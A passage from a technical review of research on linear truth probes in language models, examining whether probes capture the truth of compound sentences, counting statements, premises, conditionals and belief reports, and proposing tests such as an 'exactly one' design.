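| truth of the whole sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On such data, even a probe that ignored half of every sentence would easily pass Bao and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. Bürger and colleagues found no third direction when they included compound statements in their component analysis, but this result has the same weakness. A representation of the number of true parts would add no third direction, because true conjunctions and disjunctions contain more true parts on average than false ones.

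### Cutoffs that differ between "and" and "or"

Accuracy could detect the counting probe where AUROC does not, but only if both connectives use the same cutoff. With a cutoff of 1.5, the probe would correctly label all conjunctions but only 59% of Marks and Tegmark's disjunctions.

The published evaluations do not test probes at a single fixed cutoff. Bao and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues report AUROC, which does not depend on a choice of cutoff. *how well do truth probes generalise*, which trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, used the best cutoff for conjunctions and the best cutoff for disjunctions separately.

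Marks and Tegmark centre their data and use probes with no bias term, so their cutoff is always zero. If they centre each test set on its own mean, as they do for their plots, this also helps the counting probe. The average number of true parts is 1.41 in their conjunctions and 0.59 in their disjunctions. After centring, a score above zero therefore means that both parts of a conjunction are true, or at least one part of a disjunction. The counting probe would label every sentence in both sets correctly, but only because centring had adjusted the cutoff for the connective.

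None of these studies reports results for mixed sentences separately. The data for this already exist, since about 620 of the 1,500 sentences in each of Marks and Tegmark's compound sets should be mixed.

### Weaker results on disjunctions

The counting probe does equally well on both connectives, so it can't explain why real probes do worse on disjunctions. This difficulty also appears outside Bao and colleagues' experiment. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a *Geometry of Truth* author wrote that transfer between the disjunctions and the other datasets had never been good, but had no explanation for it. Probes trained on the conjunctions, by contrast, generalized surprisingly well to other datasets.

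*CCS on compound sentences*, a forum post, found a similar gap with contrast-consistent search. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and joined two candidate answers to the same question with "and" or "or". The prompt asked whether the combined answer was correct. The probes in this table were trained only on single answers. The figures are average accuracies.

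| Test statements | CCS, Llama 2 70B | Random probe, Llama 2 70B | CCS, Llama 3 70B | Random probe, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| single answers | 75.9% | 60.2% | 75.9% | 65.4% |
| conjunctions | 74.8% | 58.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| disjunctions | 63.8% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 55.1% |

Training CCS on disjunctions didn't help. Its accuracy on other disjunctions was 61.5% and 60.0%. Logistic regression with labels reached about 97% on every kind of statement when trained on the same kind. The activations therefore contain enough information to classify disjunctions, though a labelled probe may itself be adding up the truth values of the parts.

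The post attributes the lower performance on disjunctions to the ambiguity of "or". In the exclusive sense, "A or B" is false when both parts are true, while the labels treat it as true. This would explain the whole drop from conjunctions only if roughly half of the true disjunctions had two correct answers, which is possible, but the post doesn't give the proportion. The ambiguity can't explain a severe failure in Marks and Tegmark's data, because only 17% of the true disjunctions there have two true parts, and a probe that treated "or" as exclusive would still have an AUROC of 0.91.

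Another explanation is that the probe's direction mostly tracks whether a sentence contains anything false. Such a probe would classify conjunctions perfectly but score only 0.59 on disjunctions sampled in the same way. A model might represent sentences this way because people rarely write "Lyon is in France or Osaka is in Peru" when they know which half is true. In ordinary text, a sentence that contains an obvious falsehood is usually false as a whole.

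The two explanations predict errors on different disjunctions. If the model reads "or" as exclusive, the errors should occur when both parts are true. If any false part counts against the sentence, they should occur when only one part is true. Breaking down the existing scores by the truth of each part would be enough to compare the explanations.

The post also suggests training CCS with two extra terms that link compounds to their parts:

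$$\big[p(A \wedge B) - p(A)\,p(B)\big]^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \big[p(A \vee B) - p(A) - p(B) + p(A)\,p(B)\big]^2.$$

When every probability is 0 or 1, these terms enforce the truth tables. For probabilities in between, they are correct only if the two parts are independent. For example, if B is the negation of A and each has a probability of 0.5, the first term pushes the probability of the contradiction "A and B" towards 0.25. The post doesn't test either term.

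### Counting cities in a list

Poulis and colleagues also tested probes on counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A probe trained on two-city lists has an AUROC of about 1 on new two-city lists. On five-city lists, a probe trained on lists of the same length reaches 0.82 at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while a probe trained on two-city lists reaches only 0.57. Probes trained on plain city sentences also transfer poorly to the longer lists.

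To find where performance drops, they also trained and tested probes on lists of three and four cities. The AUROC falls from about 1 for two cities to about 0.8 for three, and hardly falls further for four or five. Truth becomes readable in the early to middle layers for two-city lists, as it does for conjunctions, but only in late layers for five-city lists, as it does for arithmetic.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from counting itself. With two cities, a model can check whether both are in the country, which is the same task as judging a conjunction, but with three or more it has to keep track of a number.

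However, adding a third city also means that a sentence can be false because too many cities match. A two-city list can't contain more than two matches, so "exactly 2" there means "at least 2", and more matches always make the sentence more likely to be true. The drop at length three could therefore come from the upper limit rather than from counting or the length of the list.

This also offers a simple explanation for the score of 0.57. Suppose the probe trained on two-city lists had learned to track the number of matching cities. It would rank "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" higher when the list contains three German cities than when it contains two, although the sentence is true only when there are two. Over the whole five-city set it should score about 0.5, provided that true and false sentences have the same number of matches on average. We would expect this drop in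 score if the probe never tracked the truth of the whole sentence, even on the two-city lists where it looked perfect.

Two further sets of sentences could separate these explanations:

| Sentence form | More than two cities? | Can too many matches make it false? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 of the following 2 cities | no | no |
| Exactly 1 of the following 2 cities | no | yes |
| At least 2 of the following 5 cities | yes | no |
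| Exactly 2 of the following 5 cities | yes | yes |

Poulis and colleagues tested the first and last forms. If keeping track of a number is the problem, probes should do well on the second form and struggle with the third. If the upper limit is the problem, the results should be reversed.

Poulis and colleagues take the 0.82 on five-city lists as evidence that the model can do the task, and so that the transfer failure can't be due to a lack of ability. But a rough estimate of the number of matches might be enough for that score. It would be enough to tell that "Exactly 5" is false when only one city matches, but often not that "Exactly 2" is false when three do. Plotting the probe's scores against how far the stated number is from the correct one would show whether the model counts exactly.

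The same difficulty with longer lists appeared in all four models, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters, and asking the model to judge correctness did not remove it. The main text treats the two-city lists as an exception to the poor transfer, but the appendix includes them among the tasks where transfer stays low. The truth direction for two-city lists accounts for only 3% of the variance at layer 25, so truth is readable there but much less prominent than in conjunctions.

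Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' own answers and probed only the last token. A model might count correctly and hold the result elsewhere, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Longer lists also make longer sentences, which could affect the probes for reasons unrelated to counting.

### A decisive test of composition

A test of whether a model represents the truth of a compound sentence should use a probe trained only on single statements, half affirmative and half negated, because a probe trained on compounds could combine the truth values of their parts itself. The probe's direction and cutoff must stay fixed after training.

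The test sentences could all share one frame, such as "Of the following two claims, both are true: Lyon is in France; Osaka is in Peru." Replacing "both are" with "at least one is" or "exactly one is" changes the logic but little else. Each pair of claims should appear in all four combinations of true and false, and the results should include a separate figure for each combination under each phrase.

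"Exactly one" is the most informative of the three. "Both" and "at least one" need only a sum and a cutoff that depends on the connective, so a probe could pass by accident if its direction happened to overlap with one that distinguishes the two phrases. No such accident can produce a good score on "exactly one". Let the probe's score be any weighted sum of the parts' truth values, with weight $u$ for the first and $v$ for the second. The two kinds of true sentence score $u$ and $v$, and the two kinds of false sentence score 0 and $u + v$. There are four comparisons between a true and a false sentence:

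$$u - 0 = u, \qquad v - (u+v) = -u, \qquad v - 0 = v, \qquad u - (u+v) = -v.$$

For every comparison the probe gets right, it gets another wrong by the same amount. If the four combinations are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights. A score well above 0.5 would require the model to have combined the truth values nonlinearly before the probe read them.

Training probes only on single statements is especially important for testing "exactly one" sentences. LLaMA-2-13B linearly represents the XOR of many pairs of features with no apparent use for it, so a probe trained on "exactly one" sentences might succeed by finding one of these XORs. A probe trained on single statements could succeed only if the model represented the truth of "exactly one" sentences along the same direction as the truth of simple facts.

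Nested sentences such as "Either A and B are both true, or C and D are both true" would extend the test. Here too, no weighted sum of the parts' truth values can classify every case correctly. The sentence is true when only A and B hold or only C and D hold, but false when only A and C hold or only B and D hold. The weighted sums for the two true cases have the same total as those for the two false cases, so no single cutoff can separate true from false.

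Conditionals are less suitable for testing probes. In elementary logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. "If Lyon is in Poland, then Osaka is in Peru" is therefore true, but many readers would reject it because the two claims are unrelated. A probe that disagreed with the truth table might simply reflect ordinary usage.

No study covered here has run this test. None reports separate results for mixed sentences or results with a single cutoff for "and" and "or", and none reports results for "exactly one" of two claims, conditionals or nested connectives. The strong transfer to conjunctions shows that the truth of the parts affects the activation at the end of the sentence, but it is not evidence that the model has applied the connective.

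### Whether the parts' truth values are stored and then used

Even perfect probe accuracy on "exactly one" statements would not show that the model computes the truth of the whole sentence from the truth values of its parts. An intervention could test this by changing the model's stored truth value for the first claim, A, and measuring whether its truth value for the whole sentence changes too.

| Connective | Other claim (B) | Should reversing A reverse the whole? |
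|---|---|---|
| and | true | yes |
| and | false | no |
| or | true | no |
| or | false | yes |
| exactly one | true or false | yes |

If the model only adds up evidence from the two claims, reversing A should shift the final activation along $t_G$ by about the same amount in every row. If it applies the connective, the shift should be large in the "yes" rows and close to zero in the "no" rows. With "exactly one", the direction of the shift should also depend on B.

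Marks and Tegmark note that models tend to store information about a clause at the punctuation mark that ends it, so a comma or semicolon after the first claim would be a natural place to intervene. Replacing the entire activation there would also replace information about which city the claim mentions, which later layers might use to recompute the claim's truth value. Shifting the activation only along the truth direction would be a cleaner test of whether the model uses the truth value itself.

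*Truth-value judgment in language models* reports the closest existing experiment. It shifted a premise's representation along a truth direction, and the representation of a later, related statement moved along that direction too. This suggests that models use stored truth values, but the experiment involved no connectives. In an experiment by Doan and colleagues, two internal quantities jointly determined the answer, which resembles a conjunction, but those quantities describe how two sentences relate to each other, not whether either is true.

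Neither experiment identifies a circuit, the specific attention heads and feed-forward units that carry out a computation. Zhou and colleagues traced a circuit for "not" in Llama-3.1-8B. The same methods could trace circuits for "and" and "or", but none of the studies covered here traces either one in a pretrained language model.

*Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025) compares transformers with two other kinds of network on a task where the network is given a logical formula and has to produce truth values that make it true. For "A and not B", a correct output is A true and B false. The task requires no knowledge of the world, so a failure can't come from a missing fact. But it is the reverse of judging a sentence, where the facts determine whether each part is true and the model has to work out whether the whole is true.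 A network could learn to find suitable values without representing, along one direction, whether a given statement is true.

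## Embedded clauses and statements that depend on a premise

A clause can also be embedded in a larger sentence, as "Lyon is in Poland" is in "Ann knows that Lyon is in Poland". The table shows how the truth of a clause P affects three sentences that contain it.

| Sentence | If P is true | If P is false |
|---|---|---|
| It is not the case that P. | false | true |
| Ann knows that P. | depends on Ann | false |
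| Ann believes that P. | depends on Ann | depends on Ann |

Factive verbs, such as "know", require the clause they embed to be true. *A New Semantic Theory of Natural Language* (2017) classifies "learn", "see" and "notice" as factive and groups most other clause-embedding verbs with "believe".

With "and" and "or", a true part never makes the sentence false, so a probe can do well by counting true parts. Embedding is harder because a true clause can make the whole sentence false or have no effect on its truth. Suppose a text says that Ann thinks Lyon is in Poland, not France. Given a later sentence about her belief, a probe could track whether the embedded clause is true, whether the whole sentence is true, or whether Ann believes the clause.

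| Sentence | Is the clause true? | Is the whole sentence true? | Does Ann accept the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann believes that Lyon is in Poland. | no | yes | yes |
| Ann knows that Lyon is in Poland. | no | no | yes |
| Ann believes that Lyon is in France. | yes | no | no |
| Ann doesn't believe that Lyon is in France. | yes | yes | no |

If the labels mark whether the whole sentence is true, a probe that follows either the clause or Ann has an AUROC of 0.5 on these four sentences. None of the studies covered here has tested a truth probe on such a set. The existing evidence comes from denials, conditionals and texts in which someone has already given an opinion.

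### Denying a whole statement

No study covered here trains a probe on plain statements and tests it on "It is not the case that P". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* deliberately used more varied negations, such as "Water contains no hydrogen atoms". Doan and colleagues included "it is not the case that", but they tested whether two sentences agree, not whether either is true.

The closest test of denial is in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, by Stefan Schouten and three colleagues. They gave models school science questions with two possible answers, followed by a sentence such as 'Answering the question with "(B) June" is incorrect'. Each sentence also had a version ending in "correct", and the probes read the activation at the full stop. If $p(h^+)$ and $p(h^-)$ are a probe's outputs for the "correct" and "incorrect" versions, its score for the answer is

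$$p(h) = \tfrac12\big(1 - p(h^-) + p(h^+)\big).$$

A probe that responded only to the answer inside the quotation marks would give both versions the same output, so this score would always be 0.5. The logistic regression and mass-mean probes reached accuracies of 89% to 98% at their best layers in Llama2-7b and Llama2-13b, which means their outputs depended on the whole sentence. Because the probes are linear, the model must already have combined the answer with "correct" or "incorrect".

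However, the probes were trained on both versions, so this does not test transfer from plain statements. The word that determines whether the statement is true also comes last. If a model can answer the question, it should assign a high probability to "incorrect" after 'Answering the question with "(B) June" is', which makes the true version the more probable text as well. The models' output probabilities gave the right answer 80% of the time in Llama2-7b and 88% in Llama2-13b. A probe that tracked text probability could therefore do well here, although it would fail on negated city sentences.

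### Premises that the text affirms or denies

In the main experiment, Schouten and colleagues placed a premise before the sentence to be judged, which they call the hypothesis. For the science questions, a premise might be 'The statement "December is during the winter for New York." is correct.' A second dataset, SNLI, contains descriptions of pictures that the model can't see. A premise might affirm or deny the description "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis might be that the children are wet. Some hypotheses follow from the premise and others contradict it.

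The models were Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and two versions of OLMo-7b, one with instruction tuning and one without. One set of probes was trained on hypotheses alone, and another on hypotheses that followed an affirmed premise.

Write $p(h; q^+)$ for the probe's output after an affirmed premise and $p(h; q^-)$ for its output after a denied one. The premise effect is $PE = p(h; q^+) - p(h)$. Four error scores express other changes as multiples of this effect:

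$$E_1 = \frac{|p(h;\tilde q) - p(h)|}{|PE|}, \qquad E_2 = \frac{|p(h;q') - p(h)|}{|PE|},$$

$$E_3 = \max\!\left(\frac{p(h;q^-) - p(h)}{PE},\, 0\right), \qquad E_4 = \frac{|p(h;q^-) - p(h;q^+)|}{|PE|}.$$

The premise $\tilde q$ consists of random letters, and the premise $q'$ is unrelated to the hypothesis. Neither should change the output, so $E_1$ and $E_2$ should be zero.

$E_3$ and $E_4$ measure how the probe responds to a denied premise. Suppose the probe gives a hypothesis 0.5 on its own and 0.9 after an affirmed premise. If it still gives 0.9 after a denied premise, the denial has made no difference, so $E_3 = 1$ and $E_4 = 0$. If it gives 0.5 instead, $E_3 = 0$ and $E_4 = 1$.

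Schouten and colleagues don't treat either pattern as wrong in itself. A low $E_3$ is consistent with a model that accepts the text as true, and a low $E_4$ with one that uses its own estimate of whether the premise is true. The results below are for mass-mean probes at their most accurate layers. The two probability columns give the average probe output for hypotheses that follow from the premise.

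| Model and data | Premise in training? | Premise affirmed | Premise denied | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | $E_3$ | $E_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b, science | no | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| 7b, science | yes | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| 7b, pictures | no | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 7b, pictures | yes | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
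| 13b, science | no | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| 13b, science | yes | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 1.33 |
| 13b, pictures | no | 0.58 | 0.56 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 13b, pictures | yes | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

On the science questions, denying a premise removed most of its effect, as expected if the model represents the whole premise sentence rather than just the claim inside it. On the pictures, denying the premise made little difference, so the probes mostly responded to the embedded description.

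This is the opposite of what we would expect if the model combined the text with information learned in training. The science premises are true, so that information could outweigh a denial. The model's only information about the pictures comes from the text, so it has nothing else to set against a denial.

The probes may have learned to detect whether the two descriptions match. Because training included only affirmed premises, a probe that did this would always be right. The form of the denial may also be partly responsible. Calling "Four children are playing in some water" incorrect could mean that there are three children, and they may still be wet. Schouten and colleagues chose to call the sentence incorrect because "four children are not playing in some water" still implies that there are four children.

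The high values of $E_1$ and $E_2$ are harder to justify, because in several rows a premise made of random letters changed the output about as much as a relevant one did. Training with premises reduced this error, but Llama2-13b was not consistently better than Llama2-7b. Scores above 1 can be partly due to a small denominator, since a relevant premise changes the output little when the model has already learned the answer.

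These scores measure coherence and can't detect a reversed probe, because reversing every output changes the sign of both the numerator and the premise effect. For example, an unsupervised variant of CCS, trained on the picture data without premises, had an accuracy of 12% at the layer in Llama2-13b where its error scores were best overall. Its average output was 0.28 for hypotheses that followed from the premise and 0.71 for those that contradicted it. The probe was probably reversed because, without the pictures or their descriptions, there was little to show which of its two answers meant "true".

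Schouten and colleagues found that every layer where probes were more accurate than chance was also sensitive to premises, so no layer held only the model's prior view. In the later layers of OLMo-7b, instruction tuning shifted the errors from $E_3$ towards $E_4$. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

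Context also changes the truth direction itself. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) compared truth directions for statements with and without context in four models and four datasets. The two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle layers. In later layers, the angle either stabilised or grew. This could explain some of the difference between the two sets of probes, although the models and data differ.

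### Moving a premise along the truth direction

Schouten and colleagues tested whether a model uses a premise's position along the truth direction when it evaluates a hypothesis. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama2-13b, they shifted the activations of affirmed science premises along this direction towards "false", at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. They then measured the hypothesis along the same direction.

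As expected, hypotheses that followed from the premise became less probable and those it contradicted became more probable. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points. This is a little over a third of the effect of an explicit denial in the same model, where changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the text lowered the mass-mean probe's output by about 28 points. The rest of the effect may come from information stored at other tokens or in other directions, or the shift may have been too small.

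Logistic regression directions had a smaller effect than mass-mean directions. All the shifts had the same length, so length can't explain the difference, but each direction's effect was measured along that same direction. Marks and Tegmark also found a smaller effect for logistic regression in their steering experiments, though their mass-mean shifts were longer.

The experiment supports the idea that a model stores a truth value for one sentence and uses it for another. It doesn't show that the model does the same for a clause inside a sentence, because each premise ended before the hypothesis began.

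### Conditionals

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested probes on conditionals of the form "Given x, P." The tests used 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were about invented entities and had the label "neither". The labels for the conditionals followed a three-valued truth table.

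| x | Label of "Given x, P." |
|---|---|
| true | same as P |
| neither | same as P |
| false | neither |

The training set had equal numbers of examples for all nine combinations of values for x and P. A probe that used only P would be right in seven of them. It would be wrong only when x is false and P is true or false, because the label is then "neither".

The main measurements leave out these cases. Dies and colleagues wanted to know how often a model's belief in P persists when P is paired with other statements the model doesn't reject, so they used only x's that the probe had labelled "true" or "neither". On those pairs, the label is the same whether it follows P alone or the whole conditional.

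The choice of x did affect the probes' results. For each P that a model believed, Dies and colleagues calculated the share of x's for which support for P stayed above a threshold. The median of the models' averages was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. But most of these x's have no bearing on P, so a fall in support is not evidence of conditional reasoning. It could reflect the sensitivity to irrelevant text that Schouten and colleagues found, or differences between the probes for single statements and those for conditionals, which were trained separately.

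The share seems to capture something about the models, not just noise. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, among beliefs with similar support, those with lower shares moved more when a user challenged them. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 of the 36.

Dies and colleagues also compared the probabilities for x, P and the conditional with the constraints that their three-valued logic imposes. At most 0.21% of pairs satisfied the constraints exactly, but most needed only small adjustments, with a median per probability of 0.015 for cities and 0.062 for word meanings. Nearly satisfying the constraints is weak evidence for a representation of the conditional, because a probe that gave the conditional the same probabilities as P would satisfy them all whenever it gave x zero probability of being false.

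Conditionals with a false x could distinguish between the two readings. A stronger test would also use probes trained only on single statements. Dies and colleagues did not try this because they aimed to measure stability.

### Probes that follow a named speaker

In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion of a film review. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, stated her opinion and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The probes classified this final claim, and the prompt encouraged the model to match it to Alice's opinion. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a probe would classify the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive", which is true whenever she thinks so.

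The activations still encoded the review's own sentiment. They formed two groups according to Alice's opinion and separated further by the review's sentiment within each group. Logistic regression trained with labels also worked well in all the experiments. The unsupervised probes detected Alice's opinion instead because it was the more prominent feature.

In another experiment, Alice's opinion on the final example was only implied. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options, and half of the texts were about companies. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was "company", where she gave a wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes on Chinchilla-70B, changing only the random starting point. The probes did well on other topics, but on the company texts almost half of them predicted the wrong answer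 Alice would give.

The probes could not have relied on matching words here, as they may have in the film experiment, because Alice had not yet answered the final question. But her expected answer was also the most natural continuation of the prompt, so a probe that tracked text probability would make the same errors as one that tracked a representation of her beliefs. Two other unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and clustering, still mostly identified the correct topic.

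Supervised truth probes may be less prone to this confusion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain true and false statements to models playing characters from earlier eras. A second probe, trained to distinguish falsehoods that people of an era believed from those they did not, had a direction nearly at right angles to the truth direction. The activations therefore represented truth largely separately from what people of the character's era believed.

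A speaker can still affect a supervised probe's output. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which two models conversed and one model's assertion shifted the other's linear representation of whether a claim was true. In the paper's own dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, a probe was fitted at the first turn and left unchanged. Its output moved with the answer the model kept after the user spoke again. It is hard to tell from such a shift whether the model has changed its assessment of the claim or is preparing to agree with the speaker.

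### Belief reports and factive verbs

The available tests of sentences like "Ann believes that P" and "Ann knows that P" examine models' answers, not their activations. They suggest that whether P is true often interferes with models' judgments about the whole sentence.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) gave ten models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. The test paired each of 500 true and 500 false claims with 18 expressions such as "think", "was told" and "don't believe". Excluding six expressions with numerical confidence levels, the gap in accuracy ranged from 50 points in favor of true claims to 14 points in favor of false ones, depending on the expression. Negated expressions like "don't believe" removed or reversed the advantage for true claims.

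That reversal resembles the behaviour of truth probes on "not", but it appears only in the models' answers. A model could represent the user's belief correctly and still answer "no" because it tends to correct false claims. In line with this, *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that models accepted false beliefs more readily when the text attributed them to someone other than the user, as in "James believes that p".

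Verbs like "think" can also suggest that the clause that follows them is false. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models on stories in which a character may be mistaken about where an object is. When the question used a non-factive verb such as "thinks", both models and people leaned towards the answer that gave the character a false belief. This may be because a speaker who was sure the clause was true would have said "knows".

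A lower probe score for "Ann thinks that Paris is in France" than for "Paris is in France" would therefore have two possible explanations. The probe might be tracking the truth of the whole sentence, which depends on what Ann thinks, or it might still be tracking the truth of the clause, which the word "thinks" has made less credible. Telling the model beforehand what Ann thinks, as in the four sentences about Lyon, would help distinguish these explanations.
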